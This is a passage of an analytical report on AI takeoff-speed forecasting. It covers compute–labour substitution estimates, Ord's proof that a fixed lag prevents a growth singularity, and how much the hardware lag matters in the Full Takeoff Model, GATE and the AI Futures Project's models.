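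| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Further gain from doubling compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6-fold | 330-fold | 1% |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold | 41% |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold | 100% |
| 0 | No gain | No gain | 100% |

When σ is high, research effort depends almost entirely on AI labour, and better chips add little. When σ is 0.5, having a thousand times as many researchers only doubles research effort, which can then grow only as fast as compute.

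A short predicted takeoff doesn't by itself justify leaving hardware out of a model, because the prediction may depend on the assumption that software research needs few extra chips. If that assumption is wrong, takeoff lasts longer, AI-designed chips have time to arrive, and they matter more when they do.

The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 model for predicting the first superhuman coder counted only labour as an input to software research. Adding experiment compute, which the project did in December 2025, pushed the predicted date about a year later.

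### What four laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on prices. If wages rise relative to the cost of compute, a company that wants research at the lowest cost will use more compute per researcher, and it will shift further if the two are easy to substitute. In their baseline equation,

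ln(K / L) = σ × ln(w / p) + constant

where K is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The estimate of σ is 2.58, so a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with about 2.6% more compute per employee. This would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

The baseline assumes that a given amount of compute is equally useful for research however large the leading models become. That may be wrong, because an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one. If researchers have to test ideas near full scale, each test takes more compute as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated a second version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which depends on research compute divided by training compute.

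In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a σ of zero means that adding researchers would produce no extra progress without more experiments. The two results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive.

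If σ is above 1, a software-only explosion is possible provided that returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1, it is possible only if each proportional improvement in software is easier to find than the last. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and many of the wages are imputed from sources such as job advertisements. The research compute figures are the weakest, because Whitfill and Wu based them all on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and year.

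The assumption is especially damaging to the second version, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which partly explains why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong, but they also point out that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the answer.

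### Replies and later evidence

One reply is that better researchers need fewer chips. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that workarounds for compute-intensive experiments could keep a software explosion going. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that AI could run smaller experiments, check them for bugs beforehand, and stop them as soon as the result is clear. AI developers could also move to research that needs less compute.

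Choosing better experiments might save the most compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster a company would progress if all its staff were as good as its best people rather than its median ones. The median answer was 6.25 times, with about 3.25 times coming from the choice of experiments. If AI becomes much better than the best humans at choosing experiments, the same chips could support much faster progress. However, the respondents were friends of the forecasters, and they estimated the effect of differences between people, which is much smaller than the 250-fold and 2,000-fold speed-ups later in the forecast.

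The AI 2027 forecast makes some allowance for scarce compute. Based on informal surveys, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that researchers with a tenth of the compute would progress at 40% of the normal rate. They conclude that researchers working 30 times as fast on the same chips would speed up progress only about sevenfold. Their 25-fold speed-up at this milestone depends on further gains from having more researchers and more skilled ones.

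Davidson and Houlden's model includes experiments as well, and takes σ to be exactly 1. Research effort is

R = L^α × C^(1 − α)

where L is AI research labour, C is compute for experiments, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on labour. Since C is constant, doubling the labour raises R by less than double, which lowers the returns to software research but never brings them to a complete stop. With σ below 1, R would approach a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden describe their choice as an important assumption, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates lie on either side of it.

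In Tadepalli's model, compute only runs AI researchers, not experiments, so the 49% chance of a software explosion applies only if a shortage of experiments doesn't prevent one.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that better algorithms come from spending on compute, which rules out a software-only explosion by assumption. The paper studies AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It notes that time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and derives that their growth rates must be proportional. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve that of the time horizon. If this is right, the supply of chips limits the speed of takeoff, and a model that sets the growth of compute in advance largely sets the speed of takeoff too.

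But their own experiments provide only limited support, and a shared trend can't show what would happen if AI labour suddenly became abundant. The trend may not have been constant either. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project thought the time horizon had been growing noticeably faster since 2024, perhaps because companies had greatly expanded one kind of training.

Chan and colleagues still considered the evidence mixed in September 2026. They think the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they don't know whether this growth is necessary. Researchers may learn little about the largest models from small experiments, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and further research might improve these methods. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring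 AI companies to report how much compute limits their progress and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. These figures could replace the single ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to apply to four companies over a decade.

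## What a fixed or minimum lag does to accelerating growth

Some takeoff models produce a singularity, a date at which growth becomes infinite. They can do this only because they assume that each discovery speeds up research immediately. In August 2026 Ord showed that any fixed delay between a discovery and its use rules out a singularity, however short the delay and however strong the feedback. Growth can still outpace every exponential curve, so a lag does not by itself make a takeoff slow. How much a lag slows takeoff depends on the strength of the feedback loop and on whether a faster loop runs alongside it.

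### Growth with no delay

Models of explosive growth often use the equation

dA/dt = k × A^p

where A is the level of technology, k sets the overall pace, and p determines how strongly the pace responds to the level. Ord calls the exponent r, but that letter already stands here for the returns to research. The two have the same threshold: if AI does all the research and its labour grows in proportion to A, p is above 1 exactly when r is.

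At the threshold, growth is exponential. Above it, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Suppose p = 2, k = 1 a year and A starts at 1. The first three doublings take 6, 3 and 1.5 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into one year, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The exact solution, A = 1/(1 − t), passes every finite level before the year ends.

A smaller exponent only postpones the date. For a starting level of 1, it is

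t* = 1 / (k × (p − 1))

With k = 1 and p = 1.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and A reaches infinity after ten years.

In this family of equations, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity in finite time. Ord traces this to raising A to a power. If dA/dt equals A × log A instead, A grows as an exponential of an exponential but stays finite at every date. Only a narrow range of equations behaves like this without a lag, but it is the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth once a lag is included.

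### Why a fixed wait rules out infinity

Ord's argument concerns the generation time, the time needed to go once around a feedback loop. Suppose a system at level A gains f(A) each time around, so that

A(n + 1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

where n counts completed loops. If every loop takes at least six months, at most twenty can finish in ten years. Each adds a finite amount, and twenty finite amounts have a finite sum. This is true whatever the function f is.

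The choice of f still strongly affects the speed of growth. Suppose f(A) = A², the same response as in the example with p = 2, and each loop takes a year. If A starts at 1, it reaches 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. The annual growth factor rises from 2 to 1,807, so A eventually overtakes any exponential. Without the delay, A would reach infinity at the end of the first year.

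Ord also gives a continuous version, a delayed differential equation:

dA/dt at time t = f(A at time t − T)

One can solve the equation in blocks of length T. During the first block, the right-hand side depends only on levels from before the start, which are all finite, so A stays finite through that block. Each later block depends only on the one before it, so A stays finite there too. Ord prefers the version with separate steps. For chips, the continuous version is probably closer to reality, because designers keep working while their earlier designs are in the fab.

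Shrinking doubling times therefore do not show that a singularity is approaching. In the yearly example, A doubles once in the first year and almost eleven times in the fifth, while the generation time stays at one year. In another example from Ord, monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, but A is still finite at every date. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which cannot be inferred from growth figures alone.

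### How quickly the lag would have to shrink

A singularity is still possible if loops get shorter without limit. It happens if and only if the durations of all the loops add up to a finite total and A grows without bound as the loops go on. Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.

Loops that last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on shrink too slowly for their total length to be finite, although about 12,000 of them fit into the first ten years. If the nth loop lasts 1/n^1.01 years instead, the total is finite.

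Ord uses these two cases to show that a singularity depends on shortening the loop, not on larger gains per loop. Even multiplying A by 2^A on each loop produces no singularity with the slightly longer loops, but adding just 1/n on the nth loop is enough to produce one with the slightly shorter loops.

The same two cases show that whether a process has a singularity can matter little in practice. Starting from A = 1, the process without a singularity passes 10^600 in just over two years, while the process with one takes about a century to reach it and grows very slowly for nearly all of that time.

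Eth and Davidson argue that real loops might keep getting shorter, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past and developers might progressively speed them up. Ord accepts this but expects training time to reach a minimum. The case for a minimum is stronger for chips because of the physical steps in wafer fabrication.

### Solomonoff's doublings

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example of a shrinking lag in 1985, which Ord revisits. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. Each doubling then makes the researchers twice as fast and halves the time to the next doubling. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on. These times sum to 4 years, so computer speed reaches infinity at year 4.

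Suppose no doubling can take less than six months. The first four doublings then finish at years 2, 3, 3.5 and 4. At year 4, the date of the supposed singularity, computers are only 16 times as fast as at the start, and their speed grows fourfold a year from then on. The next table compares different minimum doubling times.

| Shortest possible doubling | Growth by year 4 | Year when growth reaches 1,024-fold |
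|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite | Just before year 4 |
| 3 months | 32-fold | 5.25 |
| 6 months | 16-fold | 7 |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 11 |

A minimum lag delays large gains more than small ones. A six-month minimum for each doubling does not delay the first eightfold gain, because each of those three doublings would have taken at least six months anyway. It delays a 1,024-fold gain by three years.

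The table assumes that each loop yields exactly one doubling, which may be too pessimistic for chips. If AI researchers keep getting faster while a fab takes six months to produce their last design, the next design could include several doublings' worth of work. Growth would then accelerate beyond fourfold a year, but still not reach infinity. The example is too optimistic in other ways. Ord points out that faster chips have required ever more labour and capital, and that chip technology has physical limits.

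Ord thinks a real explosion might go through similar phases. Growth would speed up while AI shortened the loop, then become exponential and very fast once the generation time reached its minimum. Later it would level off as the technology approached its limits. The exponential phase depends on each loop improving AI by a fixed proportion, which Ord finds plausible.

### How much a delay slows a given loop

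The proof that growth stays finite gives no figure for how much slower it becomes. The simplest delayed loop does. Suppose growth now is k times the level of technology T years ago:

dA/dt at time t = k × (A at time t − T)

If A grows steadily at rate g, its level T years ago was lower by a factor of e^(−gT). The rate must therefore satisfy g = k × e^(−gT), and the solution is

g = W(kT) / T

where W is the Lambert function, defined by W(x) × e^W(x) = x.

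The following table is an illustration calculated from this formula, not a published forecast. It gives the continuous growth rate per year, with the doubling time in brackets. The delays of 1 and 2.5 years match Davidson's best-guess and conservative values.

| Strength of the loop, k | No delay | 1-year delay | 2.5-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 (2.8 years) | 0.20 (3.4 years) | 0.17 (4.2 years) |
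| 1 | 1 (8 months) | 0.57 (15 months) | 0.38 (22 months) |
| 5 | 5 (7 weeks) | 1.33 (6 months) | 0.76 (11 months) |

The same delay slows growth more when the loop is stronger. A one-year delay cuts the growth rate by 18% when k is 0.25, 43% when k is 1, and 73% when k is 5. With this delay, today's growth depends on the technology of a year ago, which is further below today's level when growth is faster. When k is 5, it is 73% below.

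The delay also narrows the gap in growth rates between weak and strong loops. The strongest loop in the table grows 20 times as fast as the weakest without a delay, but only 6.5 times as fast with a one-year delay. With that delay, a tenfold increase in k, from 5 to 50, would only slightly more than double the growth rate, to 2.86. Uncertainty about how strongly AI would improve chips therefore affects a forecast less when the model includes a realistic lag.

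This loop is simpler than most research models because progress never gets harder. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds rising difficulty to a delayed loop and finds an upper limit on how fast the loop can grow. In the model, a small improvement in AI makes research more productive after a delay τ. R is the ratio of the strength of this feedback to the rate at which progress gets harder. If R is above 1, the improvement grows from one cycle to the next.

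The delay does not affect whether R is above 1, but it limits how fast the improvement can grow. As research speeds up, the growth rate approaches but cannot exceed ln(R)/τ, because each cycle takes at least τ and multiplies the improvement by at most R. With R = 2 and a delay of six months, the improvement can at best double every six months. If the underlying pace of research rose tenfold, the growth rate in Burtsev's equation might go from 1 to 10 a year with no delay, but only from 0.53 to 1.17 with the six-month delay.

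### Papers that take up Ord's argument

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how a delay affects a standard model of AI research. The AI workforce depends on the technology of some months earlier, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the latest technology. The paper proves that any fixed delay prevents a singularity, however high the returns to research are. The result also holds in a version where discoveries arrive at random times.

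Over the long run, the logarithm of A in this model grows by a factor of r during each delay. With a three-month delay and r = 1.386, that logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Once growth settles into this pattern, a system that has improved a thousandfold would reach a millionfold improvement about 6.4 months later, and a trillionfold improvement about 6.4 months after that.

A delay slows the early stages of growth. Li and colleagues illustrate their model with a starting pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. From that start, the version without a delay reaches infinity in just under 17 months. Solving their equation with a three-month delay gives roughly tenfold growth by then, 50-fold after two years and nearly 5,000-fold after three. Steady doubling every 4.5 months would give about 250-fold growth in three years. The calculation with a delay probably understates early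 progress, because it assumes technology stood still before the start and no improvements were already on their way. Li and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

Li and colleagues took the value of r from Chan and colleagues, who refer readers to Ord for how the time between rounds of research could affect an explosion. According to Li and colleagues, Chan's group also takes infinite progress in its equations to mean that the model has broken down.

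Models that omit the lag can overstate the importance of the threshold for a singularity. In Tadepalli's model, the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration are the same as those for infinite growth in finite time. Ord's result implies that with a fixed lag, growth could keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity. The 49% of Tadepalli's simulations that produce an explosion are therefore better read as showing sustained acceleration than a literal singularity.

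None of these papers disputes the mathematics. The open question is the minimum duration of each loop, which is an empirical matter.

### Fast growth that stays finite

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects AI capability to become infinite. Researchers use these equations for the part of the curve before some limit applies, and a singularity marks a date by which the equation must have stopped being accurate. Some measures could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the average time between an AI system's mistakes becomes infinite if the system stops making mistakes on a particular set of tasks.

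Growth could be dangerous even if it falls well short of a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less, and a loop with a fixed lag can meet that definition. The useful measure of a lag's effect on takeoff speed is how long it postpones a given level of capability, which may be years even when nobody expects a singularity.

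### A slow hardware loop beside a faster software loop

In the cases discussed so far, every improvement has to wait before it can help produce the next one. Li and colleagues note that their proof does not cover a system with an additional channel of immediate feedback. Better algorithms come closer to providing immediate feedback than better chips do. Software still has a lag, about three months by Forethought's estimate, so Ord's argument still rules out a singularity. But software can keep improving during the much longer wait for hardware.

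The simple delayed loop can be extended to show the effect. If software and hardware each contribute to the growth of effective compute, their contributions add:

g = k(software) × e^(−g × software lag) + k(hardware) × e^(−g × hardware lag)

The next table, also an illustration, sets both strengths to 1 and the software lag to three months.

| Hardware lag | Growth rate with the hardware loop alone | Growth rate with both loops |
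|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.82 | 1.41 |
| 1 year | 0.57 | 1.10 |
| 2.5 years | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| No hardware loop | None | 0.82 |

Lengthening the hardware lag from 1 to 2.5 years reduces growth by about a third if hardware is the only feedback loop, but by 18% if there is also a software loop. With a 2.5-year lag, hardware makes growth only about a tenth faster than software would alone, even though the two loops are equally strong. By the time better chips arrive, software has improved so much that the chips add little.

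This depends on software continuing to improve without new chips for experiments. Fast loops may also run out of improvements early. Ord's example is an AI agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold, the program that organises its work. Each round might take seconds, but he doubts the agent could improve much without changes to the underlying model. His example at the slow extreme is developing a successor to EUV lithography, which takes decades.

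Software could also advance until it needed more computing power than existing infrastructure could supply. Burtsev treats this as a limit on deployment, separate from the software loop. In one set of scenarios, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level competence, and capacity grows by about 25% a year. If the software takes about twelve years to get from AGI to superintelligence, starting with eight times the capacity that AGI needs avoids any delay.

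In Burtsev's fastest software scenario, the same step takes less than half a year. Under the same assumptions about computing power, developers would then wait roughly ten years for enough capacity, even with the eightfold head start. If capacity grew 2.2-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, the wait would be about three years.

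## How far published takeoff speeds depend on the lag

Published takeoff speeds usually depend less on the hardware lag than on assumptions about software and about how much harder full automation is than partial automation. The evidence is best for the Full Takeoff Model, because Davidson and Epoch AI varied its parameters one at a time. For GATE and the models with a preset compute supply, part of the lag's effect can be calculated from their equations.

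### The Full Takeoff Model's simulations

Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn parameters. Half the draws for each parameter fell between Davidson's conservative value and his best guess, and half between his best guess and his aggressive value. He linked some parameters, so runs with fast growth in spending on software research usually had fast growth in spending on chip research too. The program rejected combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy.

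Epoch AI's *Monte Carlo analysis* gives the results for several definitions of takeoff, in years:

| Start and end of takeoff | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could automate 20% to 100% of tasks in the economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| AI could automate 20% to 100% of tasks in software and hardware research | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| AI multiplies cognitive output by 2 to 10 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 8.6 |
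| World output grows by 5% to 20% a year | 0.7 | 2.4 | 12.2 |

The headline figure, the 2.9-year median in the first row, excludes the 11% of runs in which full automation does not arrive before 2100, so it omits the slowest cases. It replaces the median of 3.6 years in the older *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*.

Changing only the assumed training requirement can move the median takeoff length by more than a year. In the main set of runs, training AI that can do every cognitive task typically requires about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. In a second set, with a typical requirement of 10^31 FLOP, the median takeoff lasts 1.7 years, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are 0.5 and 6.1 years.

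Davidson also shows how the estimate changes as he adds detail. A rough calculation in which AI contributes nothing to its own development gives about 8 years. The full model gives about 12 because it adds complications, presumably including the hardware delay. Letting AI speed up research and economic growth lowers the figure to about 5 years. Random sampling then lowers it to about 3, partly because the sampled runs tend to need a smaller increase in effective compute than his best guess assumes.

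### The parameters that matter most

To rank the parameters, Epoch AI moved each one from its aggressive to its conservative value, kept all the others at their best guesses, and compared the lengths of the two takeoffs. Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the instructions that accompany the code, describes the definition of takeoff length used for this ranking only as "complex", so it may differ somewhat from the headline measure. Davidson lists the seven most important parameters for takeoff speed, in order:

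1. the compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks
2. the effective FLOP gap, meaning how many times more effective compute this takes than training AI that can do 20% of them
3. the penalty for doing research in parallel
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. how much the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research
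7. how far AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer

The list of leading parameters includes neither the hardware adoption delay nor the returns to chip research, which determine how much chips improve for a given amount of work. Since the size of the improvement is not on the list, it is unsurprising that its timing is not either.

However, the third parameter on the list partly represents delay, since it also slows the response to a sudden increase in research input. The hardware delay's low ranking therefore doesn't show that slow responses in general are unimportant.

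### Why the hardware delay ranks low

Chips contribute only a small part of the growth in effective compute during takeoff. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide presentation of Davidson's framework, gives rough rates in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year:

| Source of growth | Last decade | During takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.4 | 0.8 |
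| Spending on training | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| FLOP per dollar | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| All three | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The median gap in the slides is about 3.5 orders of magnitude, which takes 2.7 years to cross at 1.3 orders of magnitude a year. If the hardware lag were so long that no AI-designed chip arrived in time, but ordinary chip progress continued at 0.1 a year, the total rate would fall to 1.2. Takeoff would then last 2.9 years, less than three months longer.

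In Davidson's model, spending on training runs can grow without better chips. There is also usually enough computing power to run the trained systems. On Davidson's best guesses, by the time a developer trains the first AI that can do all cognitive tasks, the world has enough computing power to run about ten trillion copies of it.

Epoch AI also tested the delay over a narrow range, from zero to 2.5 years, while the effective FLOP gap ranges from about one order of magnitude to eight. At 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, the smallest gap takes about nine months to cross and the largest more than six years. Epoch AI did not test a delay of four or five years, which is long enough for a new fab to reach full output.

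Finally, the headline measure stops at full automation, just as hardware is improving fastest. Davidson gives median doubling times, in years, at several points before full automation:

| Years before full automation | FLOP per dollar | Software | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A doubling time of 0.3 years means FLOP per dollar is improving tenfold a year. The slides' average is much lower, at 0.2 orders of magnitude, or about 1.6-fold, a year. That average seems to come from assuming that AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. So the simulations include very rapid hardware progress, but most of it comes near the end.

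These doubling times allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. If they describe chip research, and the chips on sale are a year behind, then one year before full automation the latest research would be about 3.5 times as good as the chips developers could buy. But hardware and software together are adding about 2.5 orders of magnitude a year at that point, so growth in effective compute would make up the difference in under three months. With a delay of 2.5 years, the difference would be about sevenfold and take about four months to make up.

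The estimate leaves out how scarcer computing power affects further research, so the lag probably slows takeoff by more than estimated. The estimate also combines medians from different runs. Still, a slowdown of several months would explain why the lag ranks below parameters that can change takeoff by years.

Chip supply has an effect of similar size in a later re-run of the model, *Takeoff Speeds Update*, which uses newer data on computing trends and on how much AI research current systems can automate. In its central scenario, AI passes 20% automation in 2026 and reaches full automation in late 2028. Raising the growth of semiconductor spending after "wake-up" from 19% to 40% a year shortens takeoff by about four months.

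In the same scenario, hardware efficiency improves by about four orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, and algorithms improve by six or seven. About three-quarters of the growth in AI capabilities over those two years comes after full automation. A one-year hardware delay would therefore mostly affect the period after full automation, which the headline measure leaves out.

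### What a one-at-a-time test can miss

Epoch AI itself calls the sensitivity analysis behind the ranking "superficial". *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer's detailed comments on Davidson's work, explains one weakness of the analysis, which is that a parameter may matter little when all the others have their best-guess values but a great deal when they don't. The reviewer suggested averaging each parameter's effect over many values of the others, testing parameters in pairs, and calculating each one's correlation with takeoff speed across all 10,000 runs.

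This weakness matters because the effect of the hardware delay depends on how fast software improves. The next table repeats the calculation with the slides' figures for slower software progress, keeping the gap at 3.5 orders of magnitude and the contribution from spending at 0.3 a year.

| Software progress, orders of magnitude a year | Takeoff if AI speeds up chip progress | Takeoff if the lag outlasts it | Difference |
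|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.7 years | 2.9 years | 3 months |
| 0.4 | 3.9 years | 4.4 years | 6 months |
| 0.2 | 5.0 years | 5.8 years | 10 months |

Losing AI's contribution to chips lengthens takeoff by more than three times as much when software progress is slow. The ten-month difference is close to the maximum for these rates, since some AI-designed chips would arrive during a five-year takeoff unless the lag were extremely long. But if AI tripled or quadrupled the pace of chip progress instead of doubling it, the difference would be larger in every row.

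The reviewer also objected to how Davidson handles delays in putting AI to use. Davidson partly allows for the practical difficulty of automating jobs by choosing a smaller effective FLOP gap. The reviewer accepted that this might shift the results in the right direction, but thought takeoff could follow a completely different course if the delay were modelled explicitly. The reviewer pointed out, as Ord later argued, that singularity-like growth requires such delays to approach zero, and wanted Davidson either to argue that they would or to model them directly.

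### Davidson's allowance for frictions

Davidson thought takeoff would generally last about 30% longer than in the simulations, because the model leaves out several frictions. AI developers need time to start using new systems in their own research, people whose tasks have been automated need time to move to other work, and developers have to gather data and do other laborious preparation.

None of these is a delay in manufacturing chips, so the 30% is not an estimate of the hardware lag. Davidson considered how long chip producers would take to adopt AI, which is a separate question from how long they take to build a factory. He expected no large lag in adoption because he thought that their use of AI, which would not involve the public directly, would face less regulation and less resistance from distrustful customers.

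An extra 30% adds about ten months to a 2.9-year takeoff, several times the rough estimate above for a one-year hardware delay. *Takeoff Speeds Update* also lists the model's omission of the time needed to train and deploy AI systems as a reason its takeoff is probably too fast.

Davidson also adjusted his forecast in the opposite direction, adding about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that the model can't represent. The two adjustments nearly cancel at the median, which he put at 3 years, but they widen the range considerably, with a 10th percentile of 0.3 years and a 90th percentile of 20 years.

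### Adjustment costs in GATE

GATE's equivalent of the hardware lag is the rising cost of fast expansion, which depends on two parameters that Epoch AI could estimate only loosely. Readers can test other settings for the model in Epoch AI's online playground, but the cost formula alone shows how much the settings could matter.

The next table compares the default values with the two ends of Epoch AI's ranges. In the last two columns, the planner each year spends ten times the base price of its existing chips (about $100 billion in the first year), and 30% of the chips wear out.

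| Adjustment timescale and cost exponent | Cost of doubling the stock in one year, as a multiple of base price | Growth of the stock in a year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year, exponent 3 | 2.3 | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| 2 years, exponent 4 (default) | 10 | 1.7-fold | 4.3 years |
| 4 years, exponent 5 | 156 | 1.2-fold | 14.5 years |

In GATE, the time needed for a tenfold expansion varies by more than a factor of six. The adjustment cost could therefore matter much more there than the hardware delay does in the Full Takeoff Model, where the tested range spans 2.5 years.

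These are not takeoff speeds, however, because the planner would not use the same spending rule in all three settings. With perfect foresight, it would respond to a high cost by buying earlier, so the time between two levels of automation might lengthen much less. That time should lengthen more when the planner is uncertain.

Software and chip research also reduce the amount of expansion needed. AI's progress from 10% to 100% of tasks requires about six orders of magnitude more effective training compute, and the planner can get some of that from better algorithms and from devoting a larger share of compute to training. The adjustment cost matters more when these sources contribute less.

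### Compute growth in the AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project's models have no hardware delay to vary. Lifland's upward correction to the chance of a takeoff within three years is the most direct indication of how much the missing loops could matter, but it is a judgement, not a simulation result.

Takeoff speeds also depend on other settings, many of which are uncertain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) states that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses, which readers can replace on the model's website.

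The next table uses Gan's simpler equation, in which research speed rises with the square root of compute. It keeps the amount of research needed for takeoff the same and varies only how quickly compute grows. The 18- and 36-month figures are Gan's, and the others are calculated from the same equation.

| Compute doubles | Takeoff in the main scenario | Takeoff in the slower variant |
|---|---|---|
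| Never | 32 months | 121 months |
| Every 12 months | 22 months | 52 months |
| Every 6 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| Every 3 months | 13 months | 23 months |

Compute growth matters much more when there is more research to do. Between the top and bottom rows, takeoff shortens by a factor of about 2.4 in the main scenario and more than 5 in the slower variant. Compute that doubles every six months grows eightfold in 18 months and 64-fold in three years.

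The table shows the importance of compute from every source, including chips companies have already ordered. The earlier estimates of nine days and three months suggest that AI-designed chips would account for only a small part of it.

### The representations side by side

The published models use different research laws, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of the lag. The next table applies each representation of the lag to the same research-jump test. Chip research initially adds 5% a year to the cumulative total, then its annual amount rises tenfold overnight. Each doubling of the cumulative total gives 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar, as in Davidson's model.

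Spending on chips stays constant, no chips wear out, and the starting stock equals two years of production. Installed compute starts at 1. The calculation leaves out physical limits, duplicated research and improvements already on their way to market. In the adjustment-cost row, the budget buys exactly as many chips at the moment of the jump as in the other rows.

| Representation of the lag | First better chips on sale | Installed compute after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
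|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lag | At once | 2.8 | 13 | 48 |
| Adjustment cost, with GATE's default formula | At once | 2.0 | 5.5 | 17 |
| Separate lags, as Forethought proposes: 60% of progress at once, 40% after 2.5 years | At once for some designs | 2.0 | 5.0 | 12 |
| Fixed delay of 1 year, as in the Full Takeoff Model and Ord's continuous equation | After 1 year | 1.5 | 3.3 | 13 |
| Fixed delay of 2.5 years | After 2.5 years | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
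| Exogenous compute, as in the AI Futures Project's models | Never | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

After three years, the adjustment cost, the separate lags and the one-year delay all give 12 to 17 times the starting stock. Lengthening the fixed delay from 1 year to 2.5 changes the result much more, bringing it close to that of exogenous compute. Over three years, then, the lag's length matters more than which of these forms it takes. In the first year the form matters more, because only the first three representations let any better chips arrive.

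The figures for GATE and Forethought combine each source's treatment of the lag with a research law taken from neither. GATE's default research law is much weaker, so GATE itself would respond far less to the jump. The shares for the separate lags are also only illustrative, because Forethought does not split the lag this way.

Large differences in installed compute can correspond to moderate differences in takeoff speed. The range after three years, from 2.5-fold to 48-fold, spans about 1.3 orders of magnitude. At the slides' average pace, effective compute grows by that much in one year of takeoff. If software contributed 0.2 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.8, the same growth would take almost two years.

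### When the lag decides the result

The hardware lag can determine whether a forecast gives a fast or a slow takeoff under the following conditions:

- Returns to software research are weak. Developers then depend on more and better chips to cross the effective FLOP gap, and each month without them adds more to the length of takeoff.

- Software experiments need a lot of compute. A shortage of chips then slows software as well as hardware. In the slides' median case, if the loss of AI-designed chips also halved software progress, takeoff would last 4.4 years instead of 2.7, and the lag would cost about twenty months instead of three.

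- Takeoff lasts longer than the lag. Interpolating between the published percentiles, about 85% of the Full Takeoff Model's takeoffs last more than a year and a little under 60% last more than 2.5 years. In these runs, AI-designed chips have time to arrive, so it matters how soon they do.

- Highly capable AI turns out to need little training compute. It could then arrive while the world still had too few chips to run many copies. Davidson thinks this could prevent AI from speeding up research much if the training requirement were below about 10^28 FLOP.

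- The forecast measures output instead of ability. AI that could do every task still needs enough chips, machines and buildings to do them in practice. The *Takeoff speeds report* expects chip supply to be the main limit on how many AI systems the world can run, and notes that its measures based on economic growth leave out various possible delays. The 2.4-year median for growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20% is therefore probably too short.

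- The forecast continues past full automation. Davidson expects the step from there to superintelligence to take less than a year, mainly because of software. The *slides* give the time needed to build new fabs as one reason it might take longer. If software stalled soon after full automation, that construction time could set the pace of everything that followed.
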